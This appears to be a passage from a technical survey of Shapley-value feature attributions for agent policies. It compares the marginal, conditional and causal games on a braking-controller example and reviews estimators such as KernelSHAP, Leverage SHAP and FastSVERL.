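| Marginal | B | 2.125 | 0 | 1.625 |
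| Conditional | A | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | B | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Causal | A | 2.125 | 1.625 | 0 |
| Causal | B | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The marginal game shows which inputs the policy uses to calculate its braking. A mechanic needs to know this because a burnt-out bulb is harmless under policy A and dangerous under policy B. The conditional game gives both policies the same attributions, so the mechanic can't use it to tell them apart. It measures how much an observer can learn about the braking from each reading, and under either policy the observer can learn exactly as much from the light as from the closing speed. The causal game shows how the braking would respond if someone changed a feature in the world. Under policy B, closing speed gets a share because it controls the light, which controls the brakes.

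A zero therefore means something different in each game, as *Null importance* (2026) stresses for feature attributions in general. The paper proves that a feature with no causal effect gets zero in the causal game. A zero in the marginal game concerns only the policy's inputs. Under policy B, closing speed gets zero in the marginal game even though it triggers the braking.

### The case for the marginal game

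Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal game by distinguishing a feature of the world from the number that reaches the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an explanation of the algorithm concerns the number. If an engineer cuts the cable from the light sensor and types in a 1, the other sensors still report what they measure. Overwriting one input therefore leaves the rest with their usual joint distribution, which is the one the marginal game uses. On this view, the marginal game is already a causal calculation, in which the inputs are the causes and the action is the effect. The analyst doesn't need to know how distance, speed and lights affect one another on the road.

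Their simplest example works like the warning light. A function has two inputs that are always equal and returns one of them. Only the marginal game gives all the credit to the input that the function uses.

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear functions, including three-input models fitted to smartphone motion data. They took the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and the marginal values were much closer to it than the conditional ones. However, for a linear function that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the tests can't show which game is right, though they do show how much the two can differ on real data.

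Janzing and colleagues aimed this argument at SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had defined the payoff as a conditional expectation and used the marginal expectation as an approximation that was easier to compute, which led other researchers to look for better approximations. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal expectation was the right payoff and that the later approximations made SHAP worse.

Researchers and software developers have not yet settled on which game to use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use the marginal game by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional game standard. The names are also confusing because software and papers often label the marginal game "interventional", which sounds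 like the causal game. An analyst who reports only "SHAP values" hasn't said which of the three games produced them.

### Impossible states

The marginal game calculates its payoffs partly by running the policy on combinations of readings that never occur. For example, when only closing speed is known and the gap is closing fast, half of the background states fill in the light as off. Policies A and B are formulas and give sensible answers for this combination, but a neural network that was not trained on such states may output anything.

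A third policy brakes exactly like policy A, except that it brakes at 10 m/s² if the light is on while the gap is not closing fast. Nobody could distinguish it from A or B on the road. In the state where all features equal 1, the marginal game gives 2.04 to closeness, −0.46 to closing speed and 2.17 to the light, so closing speed seems to reduce the braking. Its attribution is negative because fixing only the light at 1 triggers the emergency rule in half of the background states, which raises the payoff from 2.25 to 6.75. Fixing closing speed at 1 as well cancels the emergency braking and lowers the payoff to 3.5. The conditional game never uses those states, so its attributions remain 2.25, 0.75 and 0.75.

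Someone who favours the marginal game could reply that the emergency rule is part of the policy, and that an engineer should know about it before the light malfunctions. This is a good reply when somebody wrote the rule, but it is weaker for a neural network, whose output in such a state may be an accident of training that never affects the driving.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often impossible inputs make an explanation wrong. The data manifold is the region that real data occupy. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value, which made the point an outlier. A detector learned to identify the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those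 five features the five largest attributions. The marginal game failed to do so in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two thirds with the most, because it mixed features from different points and so created new outliers, which the detector flagged. The conditional game made far fewer mistakes.

Agents that respond to disagreement between sensors could have the same problem. But the test favours the conditional game in one respect, because its outliers are points that break a relation between features, and the marginal game breaks those same relations to calculate its payoffs. Error rates for an ordinary controller might be much lower.

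Marginal attributions can also be deliberately manipulated. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to avoid using the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, while the conditional attributions for the two networks were similar. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a related attack that alters a model's marginal explanations by changing the model only where no real data lie.

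Auditors who worry about proxies therefore have a reason to prefer the conditional game. A manufacturer could replace policy A with policy B and truthfully report that closing speed has a marginal attribution of zero. The conditional game would give the same explanation for both policies. But it would also give the light an attribution of 0.75 under policy A, so it cannot show whether a feature is a proxy or is only correlated with something the policy uses.

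The dispute is partly about what the explanation is for. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the marginal game for debugging and the conditional game for measuring how well features predict the output. It also notes that Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, rejected the marginal game because impossible inputs can give closely correlated features implausibly large attributions.

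### The best guess of the action

The conditional game also has a mathematical justification. Beechey and colleagues prove that its payoff is the least-squares estimate of the policy's action.

Write $m(S_C)$ for the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[\pi(S) \mid S_C]$, and let $g(S_C)$ be any other guess based on the same features. The error of $g$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(S) - g(S_C))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(S) - m(S_C))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m(S_C) - g(S_C))^2\big].$$

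Expanding the square also produces a cross term, twice the average of $(\pi(S) - m(S_C))(m(S_C) - g(S_C))$. Once the known features are fixed, the second factor is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term is zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $g$. The second is never negative and is zero when $g$ equals $m$, so no other guess has a smaller average squared error.

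For policy A, suppose an observer knows only that the light is on. The braking is then 1 or 6 m/s² with equal probability. As a guess of the braking, the conditional payoff of 3.5 m/s² has an average squared error of 6.25. The marginal payoff of 2.25 m/s² has an average squared error of 7.81, which is larger by the square of the 1.25 m/s² difference between the two payoffs.

However, the theorem does not address where the information comes from. A reading can predict the braking very well without influencing it, as the light does under policy A. Anyone who wants to know what the policy responds to can accept the proof and still choose the marginal game.

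Beechey and colleagues also argue that the marginal game's guarantee of a zero for unused features matters little in practice, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. I don't find this convincing, because the two games also disagree about features that a policy barely uses. If policy A braked an extra 0.01 m/s² whenever the light was on, the marginal game would give the light 0.005 m/s² and the conditional game would give it 0.7525. Their other argument, that a policy's response to an undefined state can't be interpreted, seems much stronger to me. They adopt the conditional game mainly for that reason, but their framework also works with the marginal one.

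The conditional game is harder to calculate. The analyst needs to know how the hidden features are distributed for every coalition, and with continuous features there may be no recorded state that matches the known values exactly. The analyst therefore has to estimate the distributions or train a network to learn the expectations directly. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, two packages that compute conditional importance scores give no confidence intervals with established guarantees. Errors in the estimated distributions can therefore go unnoticed.

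Conditioning can even produce an attribution with a misleading sign. Suppose ice on the road also switches on the warning light, and a simpler controller reads only $b$ and brakes at $b$ m/s². Ice and fast closing each occur half of the time, independently. When the gap is closing fast, the road is icy and the light is on, the conditional game attributes about 0.472 m/s² to closing speed, 0.056 to the light and −0.028 to the ice. The ice gets a negative value, even though it has no effect on the braking, because it changes the probability of fast closing. An observer who sees only the light puts that probability at 2/3. Learning that the road is icy lowers it to 1/2, since ice alone would switch on the light.

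This is collider bias, a false association that appears after conditioning on a shared effect of two causes. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates it with a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and a large breakfast raise blood glucose. If the glucose level is known, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so carbohydrates get a negative Shapley value, as if they protected against the disease. Martin and Haufe remove the bias by imposing the values of the other features and observing only the feature being measured for importance.

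Their method is meant to explain the disease rather than the output of a fixed model, and it doesn't transfer well to an action gap. It treats a feature as observed when the feature joins a coalition but as imposed afterwards, so the intermediate values no longer cancel when the steps along an order are added. For policy A in the original three-feature example, the formula gives 2.125, 1.625 and 0.75, which total 4.5 m/s², or 0.75 more than the gap.

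### Causes and by-products

In the causal game, the attributions still sum to the gap, and the ice gets zero. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020), which proposed this game, does not separate the features in the world from the inputs to the model. It argues that people explain events by their causes in the world, so an explanation should follow a change in one feature through to the other features it affects.

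They split each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in payoff from fixing the feature's value while the remaining hidden features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change from the resulting shift in that distribution. Under policy B, closing speed's contribution of 0.75 m/s² is entirely indirect because closing speed affects the brakes only through the light, whose own contribution of 0.75 m/s² is entirely direct. Marginal values contain only direct effects, so closing speed's contribution is zero in the marginal explanation of policy B.

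Heskes and colleagues compare the games on a linear model that uses only one of two correlated features. The question is how much credit the unused feature should get for the part of the output it predicts.

| How the features are related | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread feature causes the read one | None | Half | Half |
| Read feature causes the unread one | None | Half | None |
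| A third factor causes both | None | Half | None |
| Each affects the other | None | Half | Half |

Policy B belongs in the first row and policy A in the second. Only the causal column varies, because the other two games don't depend on why the features are correlated. The causal game reduces to the marginal game if every dependence comes from common causes, and to the conditional game if all the features affect one another. An agent's sensor readings taken at the same instant often have common causes in the previous moment and no effect on each other, in which case the causal game would be the same as the marginal one.

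Heskes and colleagues also explained a model's predictions of daily bicycle rentals in Washington. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December. The temperature was about 13°C on both days, which is cool for October and warm for December. The marginal game gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. The causal game also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so its explanations for the two days differed. Heskes and colleagues think this is closer to how people would explain the predictions, but say that user studies still need to confirm it.

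This approach requires causal knowledge. The analyst has to put the features into groups, order the groups from causes to effects, and say whether the dependence within each group comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. The analyst can't answer these questions from the data alone, because all four relations in the table can produce the same correlations. A wrong ordering would assign credit to the wrong features, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

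The asymmetric values of Frye, Rowat and Feige require less information, since they only restrict the order in which features become known. But they can change when the analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with a function of two independent features that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4, but declaring that the first precedes the second changes the attributions to 0 and 1/2. A similar change occurs for Policy A even in the marginal game. Requiring closing speed to come before the light raises the attribution to closeness from 2.125 to 2.25 m/s², though the policy ignores the light. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) finds identical symmetric and asymmetric marginal values in its small worked examples, but that result doesn't extend to policies whose features interact.

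The causal game also produces impossible states. Imposing a value on the light while leaving the closing speed alone creates the same mismatch, so the policy with the emergency rule again gets −0.46 for closing speed. A person could at least bring about this mismatch, for instance by pressing a button that tests the bulb, but a network's response to it may still be arbitrary.

### Causal and marginal values for a robot arm

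Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared two of the games on a physical agent. A small robot arm, controlled by a neural network, had to move a lever from one randomly chosen angle to another. The network was trained in two simulators and then run on the real arm. It observed eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, the lever's current angle and its target angle. It returned four commands, one for each joint and one to open or close the gripper.

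They recorded 15 runs and explained three moments from two of them, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. The other 13 runs supplied the background states. For the causal game, they put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's angle. They assumed that features in the same group influence each other.

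The causal game generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and the marginal game gave more to the two distances. The contrast was clearest while the arm was pulling, when the distances accounted for more than half of the total size of the marginal game's attributions for three of the four commands. Joint angles and distances both describe where the arm is, but the distances change because the joints move. Remman and colleagues conclude that the causal explanations agree better with intuition, because a controller can hardly move joints without information about their position.

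The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They examined three moments and judged the explanations themselves, with no known correct answer to compare against and no judgments from other users. The extra credit for the joint angles also follows largely from the ordering they chose, since features early in the ordering are also credited with their indirect effects. At the moment of grasping, the lever's current angle had the lowest overall attribution in the causal game, although the arm presumably needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. They suspect that some of the angle's credit went to features earlier in the ordering. An ordering in which the arm's position affects the lever's angle makes sense during a pull, but less so at the moment of grasping, when the arm has not yet moved the lever.

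They also describe two faults in the software. The target angle affects no other feature, but the program required a place for it in the ordering. They put it first and relied on the data to show that it had no indirect effects. This seems to have worked, since both games gave it similar values. The program also could not let two groups affect a third without one affecting the other, so they had to treat the joint angles as causes of the gripper's opening. The study therefore shows that the choice of game changes the explanation of a real robot's actions, but it is weak evidence about which explanation to prefer.

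### Retraining and masking

An analyst could also train a new model without the hidden features instead of filling them in. Frye and colleagues did this for a model that predicts whether a person has taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained 1,024 models, one for every subset of the answers, and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the conditional attributions for a single model trained on all ten. This makes sense for prediction, because a good model trained on fewer features approaches the full model's expected output given those features.

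The agreement need not hold for an agent that learns from rewards. Suppose engineers retrain the braking controller without the distance reading. A collision lowers the reward far more than an unnecessary stop, so the new agent may learn to brake at 6 m/s² whenever the gap closes fast. Closing speed alone would then have a payoff of 6, compared with a conditional payoff of 3.5. Adding closeness would not change the payoff of 6, although closeness makes a large difference to the original controller.

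Beechey and colleagues therefore object that a retrained agent solves a different problem. They add that the mismatch is worse if the original policy was poor or wasn't learned from rewards.

Masking keeps the original policy and replaces each hidden feature with a value that stands for "unknown". Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to interpret the value that way unless it encountered it in training. If the placeholder is 0, the braking controller treats a hidden distance as a clear road, so the explanation becomes a comparison with that one state. If the placeholder is −1, policy A with closeness known and closing speed masked brakes at 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 m/s², so it would speed up behind a close car. Training an agent from the start to handle missing readings would solve this, and Beechey and colleagues consider it promising, but it can't explain an existing agent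 because it changes the agent.

Another kind of retraining avoids these objections by leaving the agent unchanged and training a separate model to predict the agent's actions from whichever features are known. The least-squares result shows that the best such model returns the conditional payoff, so this is a way to calculate the conditional game rather than an alternative to it.

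## Computing the values when there are many features

Each new feature doubles the number of coalitions, and the Shapley formula needs a payoff for every coalition. Three features have 8 coalitions, and 36 features have about 69 billion. With 100 background states per payoff, an exact explanation of one action using 36 features would take almost 7 trillion runs of the policy, or about 80 days at a million runs per second. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast exact method that works for every policy.

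An analyst with many features therefore has to accept an estimate, unless the policy has a form that allows a shortcut. In either case, a policy that returns several commands, such as braking and steering, returns all of them in every run, so computing the payoffs for both takes no more runs than computing them for braking alone.

### Sampling orders

A Shapley value is an average over all orders in which the features can become known, so the simplest estimate is an average over some of them:

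1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start from the payoff of the empty coalition, which is the average action.
3. Reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in payoff that it causes.
4. Repeat for $m$ random orders and average each feature's credits.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, trace this form of the calculation to a 2009 paper by Castro, Gómez and Tejada and to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The changes along any one order add up to the action gap, so the estimates do too, even if the analyst draws only a few orders. Every order starts and ends at the same two payoffs and needs at most $n - 1$ others. With 36 features, 1,000 orders require about 35,000 payoffs, while the exact calculation requires about 69 billion.

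The estimate is correct on average, and for large $m$ its error is approximately normal with standard error $\sigma_i / \sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s credit across orders. In the braking example, closeness adds 1.75 or 2.5 m/s² with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.375 m/s². A standard error of 0.01 m/s² therefore requires (0.375 / 0.01)², or about 1,400 orders, and reducing it to 0.001 m/s² would require a hundred times as many. For a real policy, the analyst doesn't know $\sigma_i$ in advance but can estimate it from the orders already drawn.

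This calculation assumes exact payoffs. In the marginal game, the analyst can instead draw one background state for each order and fill in every hidden feature from it, so each payoff takes one run of the policy. The estimate is still correct on average but noisier. Closeness then adds 0, 2 or 5 m/s², depending on the order and the background state, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, so a standard error of 0.01 takes about 54,000 orders. In a large game, where coalitions rarely repeat, this still takes fewer runs of the policy than averaging every payoff in 1,400 orders over 1,000 background states. However, the attributions no longer sum exactly to the action gap, because each order starts from the action in its own background state.

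### Pairing each order with its reverse

In the braking example, averaging over one order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. Two features have only these two orders, but the same method is exact in many larger games. The weights from the uniqueness proof show why. They split the gap of 3.75 m/s² into 1.75 for $a$ alone, 1.25 for $b$ alone and 0.75 for the pair. In any order, a feature receives its own weight plus the weight of every pair it completes, so the pair's 0.75 goes entirely to the later feature. Reversing the order gives the 0.75 to the other feature, and averaging the two orders splits it equally, as the Shapley value requires.

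Averaging over one order and its reverse gives the correct values for any number of features if no set of three or more has a weight. This claim was already in the manual for the SHAP software, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved it after finding no proof in the literature. If a set of three has a weight, the first order gives it to the member that comes last, and the reverse order gives it to the member that came first. The middle member gets nothing, although each should get a third.

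The warning light causes this because it always matches closing speed. In the conditional game, this redundancy produces a weight of −0.75 for all three features together, although the controller's formula contains no three-way product. The exact attributions are 2.25 for closeness and 0.75 each for closing speed and the light.

| Pair of orders | Closeness | Closing speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
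| $a, b, c$ and its reverse | 2.125 | 1 | 0.625 |
| $a, c, b$ and its reverse | 2.125 | 0.625 | 1 |
| $b, a, c$ and its reverse | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Average | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Pairing still helps here, halving the variance of the estimate for closeness for the same number of orders. But it does little to reduce noise from the background states. With one background state per pair of orders in the two-feature game, the standard deviation for closeness is about 2.2, compared with 2.3 for a single order.

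Some policies treat groups of features separately, for example by adding a term for traffic to a term for the road surface. If the groups do not interact in the game, a single sampled order gives the correct total for each group, and more sampling is needed only to estimate how that total divides among the group's features. Mayer and Wüthrich demonstrated this with nine features in three separate groups.

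### Shapley values as a regression

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, obtains all the attributions at once by fitting a line to the payoffs. It looks for the additive game closest to the real one:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\varnothing \ne C \subsetneq N} w(|C|)\Big[v_s(C) - v_s(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Big]^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in N}\phi_i = v_s(N) - v_s(\varnothing).$$

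The weight $w$ depends only on a coalition's size, and the right choice of weight makes the solution equal to the Shapley values. To find it, move a little credit from feature $j$ to feature $i$. The total stays the same, and the fit changes only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. At the minimum, such a move cannot improve the fit. Setting its effect to zero gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{\sum_D w(|D|+1)\big[v_s(D \cup \{i\}) - v_s(D \cup \{j\})\big]}{\sum_D w(|D|+1)},$$

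where $D$ runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature. Subtracting the subset form of the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_D \frac{|D|!\,(n-|D|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[v_s(D \cup \{i\}) - v_s(D \cup \{j\})\big].$$

The fractions in this sum add up to 1, so the two expressions agree if $w(|D|+1)$ is proportional to $|D|!\,(n-|D|-2)!$. In terms of the coalition's size, that is

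$$w(|C|) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}.$$

If the total and all the differences between features match, every attribution matches. The formula would give infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so their payoffs enter as exact constraints, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains. The connection to regression is older than SHAP. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) traces it to a 1988 game theory paper by Charnes and colleagues.

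In the braking example, the only coalitions in the sum are $a$ alone and $b$ alone, with equal weights. The closest fit would be 1.75 and 1.25, but the total must be 3.75. Adding half of the missing 0.75 to each value worsens the fit least and gives 2.125 and 1.625.

With many features, KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weights and solves the regression on those. Each payoff helps estimate every feature's attribution, whereas a payoff in a sampled order helps estimate only the attributions of the features added just before and just after it. The sample must contain at least $n - 1$ suitably different coalitions, or the regression has no unique solution. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the error then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as it does when sampling orders.

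In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Covert and Lee proposed drawing each coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) helps explain why this works. It splits a game into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which is half the difference between their payoffs and changes sign when they are swapped. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and KernelSHAP with paired samples fits only that part. The odd part of the braking game has payoffs of −1.875 with nothing known, 0.25 with closeness known, −0.25 with closing speed known and 1.875 with both. Closeness therefore adds exactly 2.125 to the odd part whether it comes first or second, and closing speed adds exactly 1.625. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves a related result, that paired KernelSHAP gives the same attributions as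 a paired regression with an extra term for every pair of features.

Pairing may not always be worth the extra computation. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that it never increases the error of KernelSHAP in large samples, but they compare a pair of coalitions with a single one, and the pair requires twice as many payoffs. *Adalina* (2026) counts both payoffs, derives an exact condition for when pairing helps within its own family of estimators, and finds that it can make some estimates worse. But in Musco and Witter's experiments with different sample sizes, pairing reduced the squared error of their regression estimator by a factor of about four or more in every setting.

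Neither orders nor regression is better in every comparison. In a ten-feature game, Mayer and Wüthrich found that a pair of orders gave smaller errors than a pair of coalitions. But by their count, the orders need 20 payoffs and the coalitions need 2, and KernelSHAP was more accurate when both methods used the same number of payoffs. However, KernelSHAP does not preserve the totals of separate groups. In the nine-feature game, one pair of orders gave the correct total of −0.7954 for a group, while KernelSHAP with 100 paired samples gave −0.9400.

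### DeepSHAP and TreeSHAP

Sampling methods need only the policy's outputs, but DeepSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, requires the policy to be a neural network whose weights and layers the analyst can inspect. It computes the effect of each simple component, such as a weighted sum or an activation function, relative to a reference input, then multiplies these effects together from the output back to the inputs. One backward pass gives a full set of attributions for one reference, however many features there are.

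DeepSHAP's result is guaranteed to equal the Shapley values only if the features are independent and the network is linear. Suppose a network with a single unit brakes at max(2*a* + *b* − 1, 0), where *a* is closeness and *b* is closing speed, and the reference is a clear road, where both are 0. The network brakes at 2 m/s² when both features equal 1, at 1 m/s² when only closeness does, and at 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 1.5 for closeness and 0.5 for closing speed. The unit's input rises by 3 and its output by 2, so DeepSHAP multiplies each feature's part of the input by 2/3, which gives 1.33 and 0.67. These values have the correct sum but divide it wrongly between the features. A deep policy passes its inputs through many such units, and DeepSHAP's output does not indicate how far the errors have accumulated.

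TreeSHAP assumes that the policy is a decision tree or a sum of trees. Each path through a tree tests only a few features, so the algorithm can process all the coalitions that lead to the same leaf together. It can therefore calculate exact values in time that depends on the size of the trees instead of on $2^n$. Most trained agents are neural networks, so an analyst would first have to train trees to imitate the policy, and would then be explaining the imitation. The analyst also needs to check how the software fills in hidden features. Mayer and Wüthrich warn that TreeSHAP usually disagrees with the sampling methods because it uses a conditional version of the payoffs. Recent releases of the SHAP software use the conditional version by default only if the analyst supplies no background states, and otherwise use the marginal game.

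### Estimators with error guarantees

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities were a heuristic, and until recently nobody had proved how accurate KernelSHAP is with a limited sample. Musco and Witter proposed Leverage SHAP, which instead samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how strongly one data point can influence a regression. They proved that in the Shapley regression every coalition of size $|C|$ has a score of $1/\binom{n}{|C|}$, so the method picks a size uniformly at random from 1 to $n - 1$ and then a random coalition of that size.

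KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions more often than Leverage SHAP does. With 36 features, coalitions of 1 or 35 features make up about 25% of KernelSHAP's samples and about 6% of Leverage SHAP's. *Adalina* derives a different optimal sampling distribution for its own framework, in which these coalitions would make up about 13% of samples.

The guarantee for Leverage SHAP concerns the whole list of attributions. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the estimate, and let $\gamma$ compare what the best additive fit misses with what it captures. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

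$$\|\tilde{\phi} - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2 \quad \text{after} \quad O\!\left(n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\epsilon\delta}\right) \text{ payoffs.}$$

The number of payoffs grows only slightly faster than the number of features, instead of doubling with each added feature. But the $O$ omits a constant, so the theorem does not give a sample size for a particular policy. The bound also loosens as $\gamma$ grows, which happens when features interact strongly. Musco and Witter saw the same pattern in their experiments with every regression-based estimator.

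They tested the methods on eight standard datasets, using tree models so that TreeSHAP could compute the correct values. The table shows the mean squared error, relative to the squared size of the attributions, with ten payoffs per feature.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP software | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
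| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

The software's version also uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice, which accounts for most of its improvement over the basic version. Leverage SHAP roughly halved the remaining error on average and was also more accurate than sampling orders. At an error of 0.0139, the estimates are still off by about 12% of the overall size of the attributions. The trees were at most four levels deep, so no interaction could involve more than four features, and attributions for a neural policy may be harder to estimate.

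*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Tyler Chen and colleagues, 2025) later brought KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP into one theory and proved bounds for KernelSHAP as well. The paper reports consistently better results than the KernelSHAP software on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR10.

Other recent methods fit models more complex than an additive game. *PolySHAP* adds terms for interactions, which improves on KernelSHAP when there are enough samples. When samples are paired, the terms worth adding appear to be those for interactions among odd numbers of features, starting with three. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a model whose Shapley values are easy to calculate, such as a set of trees, and uses sampling to correct for the model's errors. These methods look most promising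 for policies with strong interactions, if the analyst can compute the additional payoffs. However, the published comparisons mostly concern prediction models and do not establish which estimator is best for agents.

### FastSVERL

All of these sampling methods start again with each new state. FastSVERL, by Beechey and Şimşek, instead trains neural networks in advance to produce attributions for any state in a single pass. It adapts FastSHAP, a 2021 method for prediction models. The losses below are for discrete actions, and $\pi(s,x)$ is the probability that the policy selects action $x$ in state $s$.

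One network, the characteristic model $\hat{v}_\beta$, learns the payoffs. Its input is a state in which a value outside the normal range replaces every hidden feature, and its training minimises

$$L(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\big(\pi(s,x) - \hat{v}_\beta(s,x,C)\big)^2\Big].$$

The states come from running the policy, and the options and coalitions are random. The least-squares result implies that the best possible predictions are the payoffs of the conditional game. The loss never reaches zero, even for a perfect model, because states that give the network the same input can have different action probabilities.

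A separate network, the Shapley model $\hat{\phi}_\theta$, learns the attributions by solving the KernelSHAP regression for all states at once:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\Big(v_s^x(C) - v_s^x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat{\phi}_i(s,x;\theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here the coalitions follow KernelSHAP's weights, and the payoffs $v_s^x$ come from the characteristic model. Nothing in this loss forces the attributions to sum to the right total, so FastSVERL divides any remainder equally among the features afterwards:

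$$\phi_i = \hat{\phi}_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\pi(s,x) - v_s^x(\varnothing) - \sum_{j \in N}\hat{\phi}_j\Big).$$

In the braking example, the best fit without the constraint is 1.75 and 1.25, and the correction adds 0.375 to each. This gives the exact values because the regression already gets the differences between features right, and only their total is off. The correction gives the right total even when the network is badly trained, so a correct total is not evidence that it is divided correctly among the features.

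To attribute the expected return, Beechey and Şimşek train a value network whose inputs include the explained state and the coalition, and which estimates the payoffs of the outcome game. They prove that the other models reach the exact values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the minimum, but they have no such proof for this network.

#### Learning from old data

If the agent can't collect new states, FastSVERL draws them from its replay buffer and reweights the loss. Write $\ell(s_t)$ for the loss in a stored state and $a_t$ for the action stored with it. The reweighted loss is

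$$L \approx \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)}\left[\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)}\,\ell(s_t)\right],$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that chose the stored action. Ideally, the weight would compare how often the present policy and the buffer visit the state. Those frequencies are unknown, so Beechey and Şimşek compare the probabilities of the stored action instead.

With this substitution, the weights would leave each state's share of the loss unchanged in a large buffer, although they are supposed to correct it. This is because the weights in each state average 1, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one takes. Suppose the old policy braked hard in some state with a probability of 0.2, and the new one does so with a probability of 0.8. The weight is 4 when the stored action is hard braking and 0.25 when it is not, so the average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

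Reweighting did reduce the error in the 53-state Mastermind game, so it must help in some other way. Perhaps some old policies rarely or never took the current policy's action in certain states, so those states dropped out. In a seven-state grid, however, the raw weights gave larger errors than no weights, and reweighting helped only after the weights in each batch were rescaled to sum to 1.

#### Replacing the characteristic model with single samples

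FastSVERL can also work without the characteristic model. Whenever the Shapley model's loss requires a payoff, the analyst draws one state $s'$ that agrees with the explained state on the known features and uses $\pi(s',x)$ in place of $v_s^x(C)$. For the braking controller, the target for closeness alone would be 2 or 6 at random instead of 4. The average squared error of any prediction *g* is then (4 − *g*)² + 4. The extra 4 does not depend on *g*, so the minimum is still at *g* = 4, and the noise only makes individual training steps less accurate.

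This variant requires stored states that match the known features exactly. In a large state space, the only match may be the explained state, and any coalition with only that match would then appear to have the same payoff as the full coalition. With continuous features, exact matches hardly ever occur. Beechey and Şimşek suggest training a model of the state distribution and sampling from it, but that would bring back some of the computation that this variant avoids.

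### What the FastSVERL tests establish

Beechey and Şimşek measured accuracy mainly in the 53-state version of Mastermind, which has 8 features. Over 20 runs, the models for action probabilities, expected returns and the attributions of expected returns all reached a mean squared error below 0.01. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which would be large compared with attributions such as the 0.125 in the green-square example, though the actual errors may have been well below that limit. The characteristic and Shapley models for action probabilities also came close to the exact values in a game with 15 features and over 100,000 states, which was about the largest game for which exact values could be calculated.

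They then trained the models for action probabilities on three much larger games, with ten runs each.

| Features | States | Updates for characteristic model | Updates for Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | at least 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | at least 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
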